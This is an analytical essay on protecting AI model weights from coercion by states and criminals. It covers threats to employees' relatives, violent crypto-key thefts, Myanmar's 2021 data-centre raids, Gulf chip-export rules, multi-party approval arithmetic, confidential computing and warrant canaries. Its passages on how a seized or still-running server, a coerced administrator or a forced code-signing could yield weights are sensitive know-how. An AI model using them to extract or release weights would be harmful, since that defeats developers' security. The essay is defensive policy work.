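Suppose 1,000 employees can copy a model, 300 of them have close relatives in a hostile state, and that state pressures three of the 300. Dismissing all 300 would remove those three, along with 297 people whom nobody had approached. If the company instead limited access to 20 employees chosen at random, the expected number of pressured employees who could still copy the model would fall from three to 0.06. The real benefit would be smaller, because a competent intelligence service would try to identify the 20 and target them. But the company could give 20 people and their families much more help than it could give 1,000.

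Multi-party authorisation reduces the risk further because one threatened employee cannot copy the weights alone. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve sensitive actions. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, told AI Frontiers the agency had to recognise that any trusted insider could pose a threat.

These measures deter threats only if the attacker knows about them. An agency that wrongly believes one engineer can export a model may threaten her parents anyway, and she will have trouble proving that she can't. A developer could publish the rule that no single employee can copy its weights, while keeping the names of the people involved secret. The rule protects know-how much less, since Harris and Harris's interviewees thought an expert could explain some valuable techniques in ten minutes.

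Employees need a way to report a threat without making things worse for themselves. RAND's recommendations for its third security level include channels for reporting suspicious approaches, but someone on a work visa may fear losing her job and her right to stay if she reports one. A company could promise in advance that she will keep her pay and move to other work, and could remove her access the day she reports the threat. It should agree with her on whether and when to tell the police or the FBI, because a public investigation might lead officials in her home country to punish her relatives. The company could not promise complete secrecy, since a court might order it to disclose what she said.

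Help for relatives is most useful before anyone threatens them. A company can pay for an employee's parents to visit her, or for the family to meet in a third country, so that she does not have to travel to a country where officials could stop her from leaving. It can also cover lawyers, medical care or a lost salary if officials punish a relative. Such help would reduce the harm from the smaller punishments described by the students in Amnesty's report and by Gladstone's sources, though officials could respond with harsher ones. No company can get an employee's brother out of a foreign prison, and an employee who is told otherwise might stop trusting the people she is supposed to call for help.

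## Armed force against key holders and data centres

Cryptocurrency has given criminals a steady reason to use violence to obtain digital secrets, so researchers have cases to count. Whoever has the private key to an account in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin can move the money in it, and no bank can refuse or reverse the payment. People in the business call violent thefts of these keys "wrench attacks", after a comic strip about getting a secret out of someone with a $5 wrench instead of hacking. The attackers want coins rather than AI model weights, but their victims are in much the same position as an engineer who can copy a model.

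### What the attacks on cryptocurrency owners show

Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, interviewed ten people, searched 37 online forums and analysed 146 news articles, most of them from a list kept by the security specialist Jameson Lopp. The articles described 147 incidents, of which 105 met the researchers' definition of a wrench attack, which requires force or a threat against an owner to take cryptocurrency or the means of accessing it. These 105 included 38 burglaries, 24 kidnappings, 23 robberies and six murders. The attackers demanded a key, a device or other means of access in 30 cases, and the cryptocurrency itself in 66.

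Two small groups of cases come closest to an AI developer's situation. In three cases, gangs broke into cryptocurrency companies and assaulted employees. In another five, corrupt police officers in India, Ukraine and Nigeria took victims to police stations and extorted coins from them with false reports and accusations, disguising robbery as legal process.

Seventy of the attacks succeeded, 29 failed, and the outcome of six was unclear. Where the outcome is known, the success rate is about 71 percent, which is within RAND's range for extortion by a criminal syndicate. The match means little because newspapers don't report a random selection of attacks, and because the owner of a wallet can complete the theft alone, whereas a threatened employee may control only one step of it. Some attacks failed because victims refused, handed over false access details or owned no cryptocurrency, and others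 because an exchange stopped the transaction or the police intervened.

Knowing a lot about computer security did not make people immune to attack. The researchers also found it hard to get victims to talk. Every victim they interviewed had signed up as an expert and disclosed the attack only during the interview.

Attacks have become more frequent since that study. CertiK, a company that audits cryptocurrency software, verified 72 in 2025, 75 percent more than in 2024 (CoinGeek, *Rise in wrench attacks tied to foreign networks*, 2026). CertiK (2026) counted 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier, and 33 of the 52 were in France. Home invasions rose from one to 20. CertiK also recorded $124 million of "exposure", which includes ransoms that were never paid and money that the authorities froze. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, put losses at $30 million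 by early August (Muncaster, *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses*, 2026).

The real number of attacks is higher. France's interior minister reported 77 for the same six months, more than twice CertiK's French count, which includes only cases that outsiders can verify. *France Is World’s Most Dangerous Place For Bitcoiners* (Comben, 2026) reports that the ministry had recorded 90 cases and 223 arrests by mid-August. It is less clear how fast the French problem is growing. The minister compared his 77 with 45 a year earlier, but the ministry told Cointelegraph that it had no figures for 2025 because it only began recording these events in January 2026. CertiK and the ministry also use different definitions, but it seems that outsiders can confirm fewer than half of the French cases the police know about, even though the press follows this crime closely. An AI company would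 have more reason than most victims to keep quiet about an attack.

### A name, an address and a threat

CertiK describes organisers of these attacks who buy leaked customer or tax records and combine them with social media and property data to learn where a target lives, who the relatives are and roughly how much money there is. French authorities allege that a tax official sold information about cryptocurrency investors to criminals, and in January 2026 the tax-reporting firm Waltio disclosed a breach affecting about 50,000 users. Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, told Cointelegraph that a data breach was "very likely" behind the surge in French attacks, which began in late 2024, the year of the tax leak. CertiK is more cautious, noting that France also has a large and visible cryptocurrency industry, and that European cases get more press coverage and are easier to verify.

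The people who carry out the attacks need hardly any skill. According to a confidential French police memo from January 2026, described by CoinGeek, the organisers often live abroad and use middlemen to hire people mostly under 30 with records of theft, violence or drug dealing. The 25 people charged after a sweep in May 2025 were all between 16 and 23, according to Asianet Newsable's *France Emerges As Global Epicenter For Crypto Kidnappings* (2026). AI researchers are easy to identify because their names are on their papers, but an attacker would still have to find out which of them can copy weights.

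Attackers often target relatives or acquaintances of the person who holds the key. Chainalysis found that such people made up 25 to 30 percent of targets worldwide by early 2026, and more than 40 percent in France. In one French case, kidnappers held a magistrate and her 67-year-old mother for about 30 hours because the magistrate's partner had a senior job at a cryptocurrency start-up.

On 17 April 2026, according to CertiK, kidnappers seized a South Korean traveller on the road from Genting Highlands to Kuala Lumpur and held the victim for four days at a property in Melaka. They demanded 10 million USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, from the family, who reportedly paid 3 million. The Malaysian authorities then froze and recovered 2.46 million of it and arrested three South Korean suspects. This left the kidnappers with at most 540,000 USDT, about 5 percent of their demand.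 If the ransom had been a file of model weights, recovering the disk would not have shown whether other copies existed.

### Shared keys and delayed transfers

Key holders are most vulnerable to coercion when they can move all the assets alone. In March 2026, intruders in a house near Paris used violence to make a couple transfer about €900,000 in bitcoin on the spot. CertiK recommends using wallets that no single person can empty and limiting how fast money can leave them.

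A two-of-three wallet, for example, requires signatures from two of its three key holders for each transfer. If they live in different cities, attackers who force one of them to sign at gunpoint still can't move the coins. A withdrawal delay makes a large transfer wait for, say, 48 hours, during which another key holder can cancel it. The attackers then have to hold their victim for two days while the police search.

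Shared keys and delays limit what a victim can give up, but they don't necessarily make her safer, and a delay could lengthen her captivity. A ransom demand can also get around shared keys, because the other key holders may sign willingly to save a friend, just as the family in Malaysia paid. A rule that several employees must approve any copying of weights would have the same weakness if the approvers knew that a colleague's life depended on their answer.

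Security researchers outside AI have begun to separate physical coercion from hacking. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) argues for treating it as its own category because it compromises a person rather than the software, and because the owner of a private key has no institution to turn to for recovery.

### Soldiers in Myanmar's data centres

Soldiers who take a building can control everyone in it at once, without first finding out who has access to what. Before dawn on 1 February 2021, as Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government, soldiers with rifles and wire cutters entered data centres in Yangon and other cities. They ordered technicians at telecom operators, at gunpoint, to switch off the internet (Japan Times 2021, reprinting a *New York Times* report). According to an eyewitness and a person briefed on the events, they also cut wires without knowing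 what the wires did. The soldiers wanted control over internet access. AI weights were not at stake, and the report does not mention the soldiers taking any data.

They may have gone in person because they had no central switch. Internet Society's *National shutdown* notes that internet providers lost service at different times and to different degrees that day, which suggests no such switch existed.

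After the raids the army mostly used orders. It put Signal Corps officers in charge of the telecommunications department, according to *A digital firewall in Myanmar built with guns and wire cutters*, reprinted in full in Deccan Herald. The two foreign-owned operators, Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar, complied with demands to cut the internet every night and to block sites such as Facebook. Officials also sent them a draft law giving the military wide access to users' data and told them they could not reject it. Telenor said it complied with one shutdown order because of local law and the safety of its employees, according to *Myanmar*, a human-rights statement issued in the first week after the coup. By then the two reasons were hard to tell apart, because the army had both issued the orders and sent the soldiers.

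### What a seized AI data centre would yield

Soldiers who did the same at an AI data centre would have the machines, but not necessarily the weights. A careful developer keeps the weights encrypted on disk and the key in a separate system, which can be in another country. When a server starts up, it identifies itself to that system, receives the key, decrypts the file and loads the weights into the memory of its AI chips, which need them there to answer questions. If somebody cuts the power, the memory loses its contents within seconds or minutes, leaving only a disk that nobody on the site can read. Soldiers who cut wires at random, as they did in Myanmar, might lose their chance of getting the model.

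A server that is still running is much more useful to attackers than one that has been shut down. RAND assumes that commercial models have to be available online almost constantly, so usable weights are in memory day and night. Someone who has an administrator's password, or who threatens an administrator with a gun, might be able to make a server write the weights to a drive. The size of the file hardly matters to attackers who control the building, since a two-terabyte model would take about 17 minutes to copy at two gigabytes per second.

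How much local staff can be forced to do depends on how the developer has set up the system. Technicians who only replace broken parts and maintain the cooling may have no way to read the memory. Some recent chips can hide the contents of memory even from the machine's administrator. This protects well against a coerced technician, but it is less certain to hold against a state laboratory that can keep the hardware powered and attach instruments to it for months.

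The developer could respond from abroad by refusing to issue more keys, which would stop servers from restarting but would leave the weights that are already in memory. To remove those, it would have to send a shutdown command, which the soldiers could block by cutting the outside connection first. A server can be programmed to stop automatically when it loses contact with headquarters, but it would then also stop during every ordinary network fault, which a company that sells round-the-clock access may not want.

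An armed force that seizes a data centre gets the chips even if it doesn't obtain a copy of the weights, and it may be able to use the model for as long as the system runs. Some customers, such as defence ministries, want systems with no outside connection. The keys to those systems have to be kept on site, so anyone who seizes the building also gets the keys.

### Host states and the Gulf data centres

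The host state is best placed to seize a data centre because it has less reason than an invader to fear retaliation. There is no public record of a state seizing an AI data centre to get weights, but developers and cloud companies are now placing very large sites abroad. The biggest plans are in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates' Stargate project is to host five gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*. Five gigawatts is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

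The Emirati government would have little need for soldiers. G42, the country's main AI company, is state-backed, so the government could give it instructions at the sites it runs. At sites run by American companies, the government would still control the electricity supply, the roads, and the residence permits of most skilled staff, who are largely recruited from abroad. American courts can order an American company to retrieve a file stored overseas, but such an order would not get its staff into a site that Emirati police had closed.

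The US government first tried to manage the risks of these sites through export licences for chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved enough Nvidia chips for G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In July 2026 it dropped the licence requirement for many buyers in the Emirates. Under the new rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups can receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

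- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and a related company, Core42, until 6 April 2027, after which they must have become American companies or apply again
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

The rule covers shipments of chips and other goods. It sets no terms for model weights on the sites or for what should happen if the host government takes over a site. The armed forces that could enter a data centre are on the list of trusted recipients.

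The Commerce Department justifies the change by saying that the Emirates is a close military partner with effective export controls, and that an American export control officer works there with the local authorities. Other Emirati companies still need licences, as does anyone whose planned use falls under separate restrictions, such as those on weapons. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), said in its announcement that the Emirates had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American data centres.

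Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) criticises the change. G42 can now host frontier models without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments, and the limits on remote access from China, which were part of the licences, have gone too. Protecting weights from cyber theft may become harder, since the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the region, and the Emirates appears to have made no new security commitments in return. These concerns are mostly about Chinese access and hackers, with much less attention to the possibility that the host government itself might want the weights.

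Researchers have suggested firmer terms. An article in War on the Rocks proposes standard agreements that would bind model weights to secure enclaves (protected areas of a chip that the operator cannot read), track chips and the work they do, and include "snapback" clauses, which restore restrictions if a partner breaks the terms. New Lines Institute proposes a two-tier system of penalties based on how often and when chips are diverted to American adversaries. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study of these partnerships by Georgetown's CSET, found that the Emirati and Saudi projects differ considerably in how much operational control the United States has and how much sovereignty the host keeps. Penalties would not recover a copied model, so of these proposals only the enclaves would directly protect the weights from a host government.

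Penalties may still be the better deterrent. A copied model is out of date within a year or so, and a host state that seized one could lose its supply of chips and perhaps its military protection. A government that has planned its economy around American technology would be foolish to take that risk. But penalties may not deter a new government that didn't sign the agreement, or one that no longer values the relationship. Myanmar's foreign telecom operators made their arrangements under a partly civilian government, and the soldiers who arrived during the February 2021 coup had little interest in them.

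War adds a risk that no agreement with the host country can remove. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates early in the 2026 conflict. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in March and were still offline when Just Security published its article in July. A missile strike doesn't give the attacker the weights, and a developer normally has other copies. But the weights could be stolen afterwards if the operator evacuates its staff and leaves the disks in a damaged building with the host country's soldiers outside.

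## Which defences hold against each kind of pressure

A defence against court orders, threats to employees or seizure by soldiers works if the people the coercer can reach are unable to do what he wants, even together, or if somebody he can't reach finds out in time to stop it. For example, disks left in an abandoned data centre are useless to soldiers if nobody they can reach is able to decrypt them.

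### Ten cases compared

| Case | Target | Demand | Penalty | Basis of the attacker's reach | Could the target refuse? | Who noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2004 | Beijing office | One user's records and email | Unstated, possibly prison | Local office and staff | Not safely | Headquarters, 17 months later | Office complied, user went to prison |
| Lavabit, 2013 | Owner and company | Keys protecting every user | $5,000 a day | Home-state court | Only by appealing or closing | The public, after the service closed | Owner gave up the keys |
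| David Miranda, 2013 | Traveller | Files and passwords | Prison | His stopover at Heathrow | Only by risking prosecution | His partner and the press | Police kept the devices, but much stayed encrypted |
| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Company | New software to unlock a phone | Contempt of court | Home-state court | It contested the order | The public, at once | FBI found another way in |
| Liu family, 2018–21 | Two visiting children | Their father's return, by their account | Exit ban | Their presence in China | The father could | The press | China let them go without him |
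| Google in Moscow, 2021 | Local executive | Removal of a voting app | Prison | Staff living in Russia | Headquarters could | Users, once the app had gone | Google removed the app |
| Myanmar, 2021 | Data-centre technicians | Internet shutdown | Soldiers with rifles | Buildings in the country | No | The whole country | Internet went down |
| Apple and the UK, 2025–26 | Company | Access to encrypted backups | Injunction, then contempt | Apple's business in Britain | Partly, by withdrawing a feature | The press, within weeks | Notice narrowed, case pending |
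| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Company | Wider military use of Claude | Blacklisting | Home-state contracts and law | Yes, at a cost | The public, within days | Blacklisted, courts disagreed |
| Malaysian kidnapping, 2026 | Hostage's family | 10 million USDT | Harm to the hostage | A traveller on a road | Only by risking a life | The police | Family paid 3 million, police recovered most of it |

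None of these attackers asked for a copy of an AI model's weights, and only the Pentagon's dispute concerned an AI model at all.

Apple, Anthropic and the Liu family's father all held out, at least in part. Their disputes lasted for weeks or years and became public while the pressure continued. Officials in Moscow and soldiers in Myanmar got what they wanted within about a day, too fast for publicity to help. Yahoo's headquarters and Lavabit's customers learned of the demands only after the data or keys had been handed over. Resistance may look more successful in this table than it is, because a company that gives in to a secret order usually leaves no public record.

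Threatening one person achieves little if she can't do what the attacker wants alone. Requiring several people to act together doesn't help against an order to the whole company, because the order binds all of them. The company then needs a system that makes compliance impossible, a way for outsiders to notice, or a law in another country that forbids it to comply. It can also sue, as Anthropic did over its blacklisting, but a lawsuit protects the weights only if the order is on hold until the judgment, because a judge who strikes it down months later can't retrieve a copy.

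### Short access lists and shared approval

Access to weights is easier to limit than access to know-how because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers. RAND's third security level allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights, with limits on the output, at most 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to make copies. Permissions expire unless someone renews them. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

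A short access list is not enough by itself, because if any of the 20 people on it can copy the weights alone, an attacker needs only one of them.

Multi-party authorisation means that the system blocks an action until several people approve it. RAND's third level requires this for each new copy of the full weights, and one of the approvers must be a senior executive, such as the head of information security. At least two people must also approve any change to sensitive code. The fourth level adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect, so that other staff can see them and object.

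The approval rule fails if people can get round it. RAND warns about override commands and about tools that can open the files without going through the approval system. Approvers who click "yes" out of habit are no protection either, so each needs to know what a copy is for and where it is going. The senior executive can also be a weakness, because officials would probably address a legal order to that person.

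### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and they only show how the risks combine. Suppose that over some period an attacker has a 0.1 chance of coercing any given approver. If one approver can release the weights, the chance of failure is 0.1. If three of five must agree, and each is coerced independently of the others, the chance that at least three give in is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

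which is about one-twelfth of the risk with one approver.

If there is also a 0.05 chance that the state issues an order binding the whole company, which all five approvers obey, the total risk becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 0.058. Most of that comes from the order. Requiring four approvers out of seven cuts the risk from individual threats to 0.0027, but the total falls only to 0.053. Adding more approvers in the same country can't bring the total below 0.05.

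The calculation also assumes that approvers are coerced independently of one another. Suppose instead that an intelligence service has a 0.2 chance of targeting all five at once, and that each then gives in with probability 0.5. Each approver's own risk is still 0.1, but the chance that at least three of the five give in is now 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same as with a single approver. Shared approval therefore works best against criminals and opportunists who have a hold over one employee, and is less effective against an agency that knows the rule and has the staff to pressure a whole team.

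### Approvers in other countries

Suppose the company keeps the three-of-five rule but moves three approvers to three different countries. An order from the home state now produces only two approvals, so the government needs one more from abroad. If it has a 0.1 chance of coercing each foreign approver, it gets at least one with probability 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27. The total risk falls from 0.058 to about 0.022.

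Foreign approvers add risk because their host states can also order them to sign. If each of the three host states has a 0.05 chance of doing so, the total risk rises to 0.034. This is still lower than with every approver at home, and it overstates the danger because it includes cases where rival governments would have to pool the approvals they extracted.

| Arrangement | Chance that a copy gets out |
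|---|---|
| One approver, threats only | 0.100 |
| Three of five, threats only | 0.009 |
| Three of five at home, with a possible home-state order | 0.058 |
| Four of seven at home, with a possible home-state order | 0.053 |
| Three of five, with three approvers abroad | 0.022 |
| The same, if host states can also issue orders | 0.034 |
| Three approvers abroad, but the home state can order a change to the rule | 0.058 |

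The last row is the most serious problem for this defence. A government that can't get a third signature may order the company to accept two, replace the foreign approvers with headquarters staff, or write software that skips the check. Such an order is plausible, since British technical capability notices already make companies change their services, as Liberty (2026) points out.

Foreign approvers are useful only if changing the approval rule also needs their consent. The company can split the decryption key into five pieces, any three of which rebuild it, so that no software update can remove the need for three pieces. But it must do this before an order arrives and then destroy every complete copy of the key. The approvers shouldn't be ordinary employees, whom headquarters could instruct or dismiss. An independent foundation or law firm with a contractual right to refuse would be harder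 to overrule.

A similar arrangement already protects the key that authenticates the internet's central directory of names. The key works only when at least three of seven trusted representatives, drawn from several countries, take part. But both sites that hold it are in the United States, so the representatives have to travel there to use it, which puts them within the US government's reach during the visit.

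### Systems that cannot release the weights

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that holds a key and uses it on request without revealing it. The module alone protects weights poorly, because a coerced administrator can use it to decrypt the file and then copy the result. For its fifth security level, RAND proposes a similar device that holds the weights themselves. It could run and fine-tune the model, but its hardware would have no means of exporting the weights. Soldiers who seized such a device might be able to use the model but could not easily extract the weights.

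RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and did not settle how one would pass weights to another when a developer needed more capacity. Developers might also have to train models outside these devices, on an isolated network where engineers could still handle the weights. An order received during training could then require the developer to hand them over.

Confidential computing is closer to ordinary practice and belongs to RAND's fourth level. A protected area of the chip creates its own key, decrypts the weights internally and runs only code that the developer has checked and signed. That code should return only the model's answers. RAND noted in 2024 that the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attack.

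Legal compulsion is more likely to get round confidential computing by forcing someone to sign new code that releases the weights, which is close to what the FBI wanted from Apple in 2016. To prevent this, the developer has to put the signing key under shared control or make the device refuse new code altogether. Apple chose the stricter option for the hardware that protects the recovery of customers' saved passwords, and says it has destroyed the access cards needed to change the firmware. Refusing new code also means that errors in the system can't be fixed.

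RAND's fifth level applies the same idea to keys by having no recovery procedure. An employee who loses a password or security key loses whatever it protected. An attacker therefore gains nothing by threatening the help desk, but the developer could lose a very expensive model through carelessness. Keeping several copies can reduce this risk, though each copy is another possible target.

Limits on outgoing data slow copying but don't prevent it. One of RAND's options at the third level lets up to 50 researchers each take a gigabyte a month out of a secure environment. One researcher would take about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, and all 50 together would take 20 months. But a model often works well with its weights stored less precisely, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the file or less,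 which cuts the 20 months to two. The fourth level limits everything leaving the storage system to about 5 percent of the file's size a year, using cables that can't carry more. Even a tenth of the file would then take two years.

Some experts considered bandwidth limits an excellent tool, while others thought they would hamper legitimate work and achieve nothing. They seem most useful against a coerced researcher, because he would have to keep copying for months, giving his colleagues and the monitoring system time to detect it. They don't stop a company that has been ordered to hand over its weights, because its engineers can install a faster cable.

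Apple's dispute with the British government shows the limits of technical impossibility as a defence. *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's guidance that the company could not open accounts under Advanced Data Protection or switch the feature off for existing users. But Apple could and did stop offering the feature to new customers.

A government might accept that an AI developer's current weights are locked away but forbid the developer to lock up those of its next model. Since models go out of date quickly, the government would lose little by waiting.

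American judges generally accept a genuine inability to comply as a defence to civil contempt, but not if the company made itself unable to comply so that it could evade an order. A developer whose system prevents it from handing over the weights therefore has a much stronger position if it built that system years earlier, for ordinary security reasons, and described it in public.

### Making a secret order visible

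People could tell something was wrong because Apple had to withdraw a feature that customers could see. The Record notes that Apple did not confirm the reason, and would have broken the law by doing so if the reason was a technical capability notice. Customers wouldn't notice if a model's weights were copied, because the model would give the same answers, so the developer would have to set up a warning sign in advance.

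A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of every version of its software in a public log that nobody can alter without detection, and set its machines to run only the versions in the log. Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, a service introduced in 2024 that processes customers' AI requests on Apple's servers. If a developer's confidential-computing hardware ran only logged code, it would not run a secret version that exported the weights. The company would have to publish that version first, and outsiders could examine it.

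Making machines accept only published software updates protects the weights only if somebody reviews those updates. The developer has to publish the program itself, because a fingerprint alone doesn't show what the program does. Even then, an export function can be disguised as a bug fix, and the weights may be copied before reviewers finish reading the code. A compulsory delay between publication and use, such as a week, would give reviewers a chance to catch the problem first. Officials could forbid the developer to publish anything, but its machines would then stop accepting updates, which outsiders would notice.

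Another option is a "warrant canary", a regular statement that a company has not received a secret order, which the company omits once it receives one. Reddit said in its transparency report for 2014 that it had never received a national security letter or any other classified request for user information. The next year's report left this out, and the chief executive said that lawyers had advised him not to comment either way. Readers could guess that an order had arrived, but not what it demanded or whether Reddit had complied.

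A warrant canary is a published statement that a company has received no secret order. It can give only one warning, because the company can't truthfully restore it after an order arrives. A company may also remove it on a cautious lawyer's advice when no order exists. Courts have not clearly settled whether a government may force a company to keep publishing a false statement. British law makes even the existence of a notice secret, so stopping the statement might be an offence. A canary costs very little, but it can't show whether a copy of the weights has left the company.

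Even a public dispute may reveal little more than the existence of an order. The British tribunal rejected the campaign groups' request for the terms of any revised notice to Apple in 2025, according to Computer Weekly. In September 2026 Apple was still asking permission to confirm that a notice existed, according to a press report that Tsai relays. A foreign approver asked to release the weights learns much more, because she can see what the government wants before it gets it, and the home state's secrecy law may not bind her.

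### Keeping weights out of a country

If a company keeps its model weights out of a country, police and soldiers there cannot seize a machine that holds them. The company must also prevent local staff from fetching the weights over the network, and avoid cloud operators whose parent company is based in that country.

A developer can't use this method against its home state, where its executives live and its owners can be sued. Moving copies abroad may also need permission, as it briefly did for two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

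A legal ban on transferring weights can also help a company resist a host state. If American law forbids the transfer of weights to foreigners, the manager of an overseas office can truthfully say that handing them over would be a crime in the United States. Courts that take foreign law into account may be persuaded. But no general American rule of this kind covers weights, and a developer can't rely on a temporary order that its government may withdraw at any time.

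Even when a company cannot hand over model weights, or foreign law forbids it, the person who has to explain this may still be in danger. Brazilian police jailed a Facebook executive in 2016 over messages that WhatsApp said it did not have. A company that designs a system nobody can open should tell officials about it before any dispute, and still have help ready for threatened staff and their relatives.

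### Should courts and regulators have a way in?

These systems block justified orders as well as unjustified ones, and the British government objects to Apple's encryption for the same reason. Unlike a kidnapper's demand, a court order has gone through a legal process, and a private company has no obvious right to put its property beyond the law. Foreign approvers make this worse, because they can block a judge's decision even though no local voter chose them.

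The objection is weaker for model weights than for messages. A suspect's messages may be the only evidence of a crime, so a system that hides them from the police does real harm. Weights are rarely evidence of what a user did. Records of the user's conversations are more likely to help an investigation, and a developer can store those separately and disclose them under a warrant.

Regulators can also do most of their work without a copy of the weights. To test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, they need to run it, which the developer can let them do inside the protected system. A regulator who suspects a hidden flaw may need to study the weights directly, but inspectors could do this under supervision on an isolated network. Courts can also order a company to delete a model without obtaining a copy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-app company,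 delete models it had built from users' pictures, and did not require the company to hand them over.

A system with no export function makes some legitimate requests harder to meet. In a trade-secrets trial, one company may claim that another's model is a stolen copy, and the judge may want independent experts to compare the two files. If a developer goes bankrupt, creditors or a government may have good reason to move its model to new machines. The developer could add a procedure for releasing the weights in such cases, with a judge as one of the required approvers, but any such procedure would also be open to whoever controls the court later.

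A reasonable compromise is to let the authorities inspect, restrict, stop or delete a model, but require consent from people in more than one country to export the weights. This leaves the developer exposed to an unjust shutdown, such as the one Myanmar's soldiers imposed on the internet. But a court can later reverse a shutdown, while it can't undo the release of a copy.

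## Ways for a security framework to count jurisdiction and coercion

Defences such as approvers in several countries are worthwhile only if the developer knows which states have power over its people and machines. RAND's framework ranks attackers by skill, money and staff, so it is little help in identifying those states.

### Two states that change places

Suppose two states, Arden and Belmar, want the weights of a developer called Kestrel. Arden has excellent hackers, but Kestrel has no staff, servers or investors there, and none of its employees has family there. Belmar has poor hackers. Over a year, Arden has a 0.5 chance of getting the weights and Belmar has a 0.05 chance. Kestrel then opens an office in Belmar with engineers who can copy the weights, and Belmar's police can threaten those engineers with prison. Belmar's chance rises to 0.7, while Arden's stays at about 0.5. Belmar is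 now more likely than Arden to get the weights, although neither state has improved its hacking or changed its laws. Belmar's chance would also rise if Kestrel gave copying rights to an engineer at headquarters whose parents live in Belmar.

A single scale works only if a higher-ranked attacker has at least as good a chance as a lower-ranked one against every target. Arden and Belmar can't be ranked this way because Belmar does better against the developers it can reach, while Arden does better against the rest. RAND's "monotonic" classes are based on this condition, so they would rank Arden far above Belmar, even though Arden's officers cannot arrest anyone in Belmar.

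Feasibility therefore depends on the pair of attacker and target, and an average over many targets hides this. Suppose there are 100 developers, ten of which have an office like Kestrel's. Belmar's average chance is

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.115,

which earns it a feasibility score of 1, the lowest, while Arden gets a 3. For the ten exposed developers, Belmar's score should be 4. Averages do less harm with ordinary hacking, because most technology companies run similar software and an attacker's chances vary less from one to the next.

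Arden could try to extend its reach into Belmar by bribing a police chief or hiring a gang there. A rich state is therefore more dangerous than its hackers alone would make it. But Arden would have to tell outsiders what it wants, and its money does not make Belmar any weaker.

### Keeping one scale, or adding to it

The simplest response is to keep the single scale and add a written caveat, as RAND did. This is reasonable if the most worrying states have both kinds of power, as China does with its skilled hackers and its authority over the relatives of many AI researchers. A developer that prepares for the top class of attacker is then preparing for much of what such a state could do. The scheme also leaves room for judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who call their extension of it "descriptive rather than prescriptive", set out the protection needed against each class of attacker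 and let the developer choose which class to prepare for. A security chief who knows about Belmar could treat it as a stronger attacker.

Five levels are also easy to write into a contract or a law. A framework with a separate entry for every country could bring back the "idiosyncratic" company standards that RAND wanted to avoid.

But a caveat doesn't change a developer's security level, however exposed the developer is. Moving Belmar up the scale can also lead a developer to buy the wrong protection. Kestrel would pay for better defenses against hackers of a kind Belmar doesn't have, when it could instead remove its Belmar office's permission to copy the weights.

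A framework could instead put a separate exposure rating for each state next to the security level. The rating would cover staff, their relatives, sites, suppliers and owners. Much of this is easier to check than a foreign agency's hacking skill. Kestrel's board could also use the rating to see how much an office in Belmar would weaken security before approving the lease. RAND already lets a developer have one level for its weights and another for its insights, so adding a second rating would not be a large change.

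The main objection is that someone has to collect facts about employees' families, and these records carry the same risk of theft as screening records. Managers might also start to treat relatives abroad as a fault in the employee. And a rating of exposure measures only how much power a state has over a developer, not how willing the state is to use it. For example, Norway may have as much power over a data centre in Oslo as Belmar has over one in its own capital.

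Another option is to write specific scenarios into the tests for each level:

- A man threatens an approver's son and demands a copy of the weights by morning.
- Police in a host state occupy a data centre and order the technicians to help them.
- The home state secretly orders the company to sign software that exports the weights.

The developer would pass if no copy of the weights could leave, or if someone outside the attacker's reach would find out in time to stop it. This test would not require an estimate of how likely a kidnapping is. Assessors could run the technical part on the real system with a harmless file while a volunteer played the threatened approver. They could not ethically learn how an approver would react to a real threat, so they should assume the approver would give in.

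It is hard to decide which level each scenario belongs to. Any state with a police force and a vague law can issue a secret order, so placing one at SL5, as if it required a very advanced attacker, would repeat the mistake of treating reach as an advanced form of hacking. It would be better to run each scenario at every level wherever the developer's exposure makes that scenario possible. The tests would then depend on the exposure rating, so the two additions work better together than either does alone.

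### Is a lawful order an attack?

A framework could also leave lawful orders to courts, contracts and diplomacy. RAND limited its 2024 report to the risk of "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, and weights handed over under a court order have not been stolen. Security engineers have no mandate to decide which laws their employer follows. If a framework listed courts as attackers, governments would be reluctant to adopt it, and some employees might feel entitled to obstruct a justified order.

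The other remedies have also had some success. American diplomacy seems to have helped narrow Britain's demand on Apple, and a California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. A contract can require a cloud operator to challenge an order and, where the law allows, to notify the customer.

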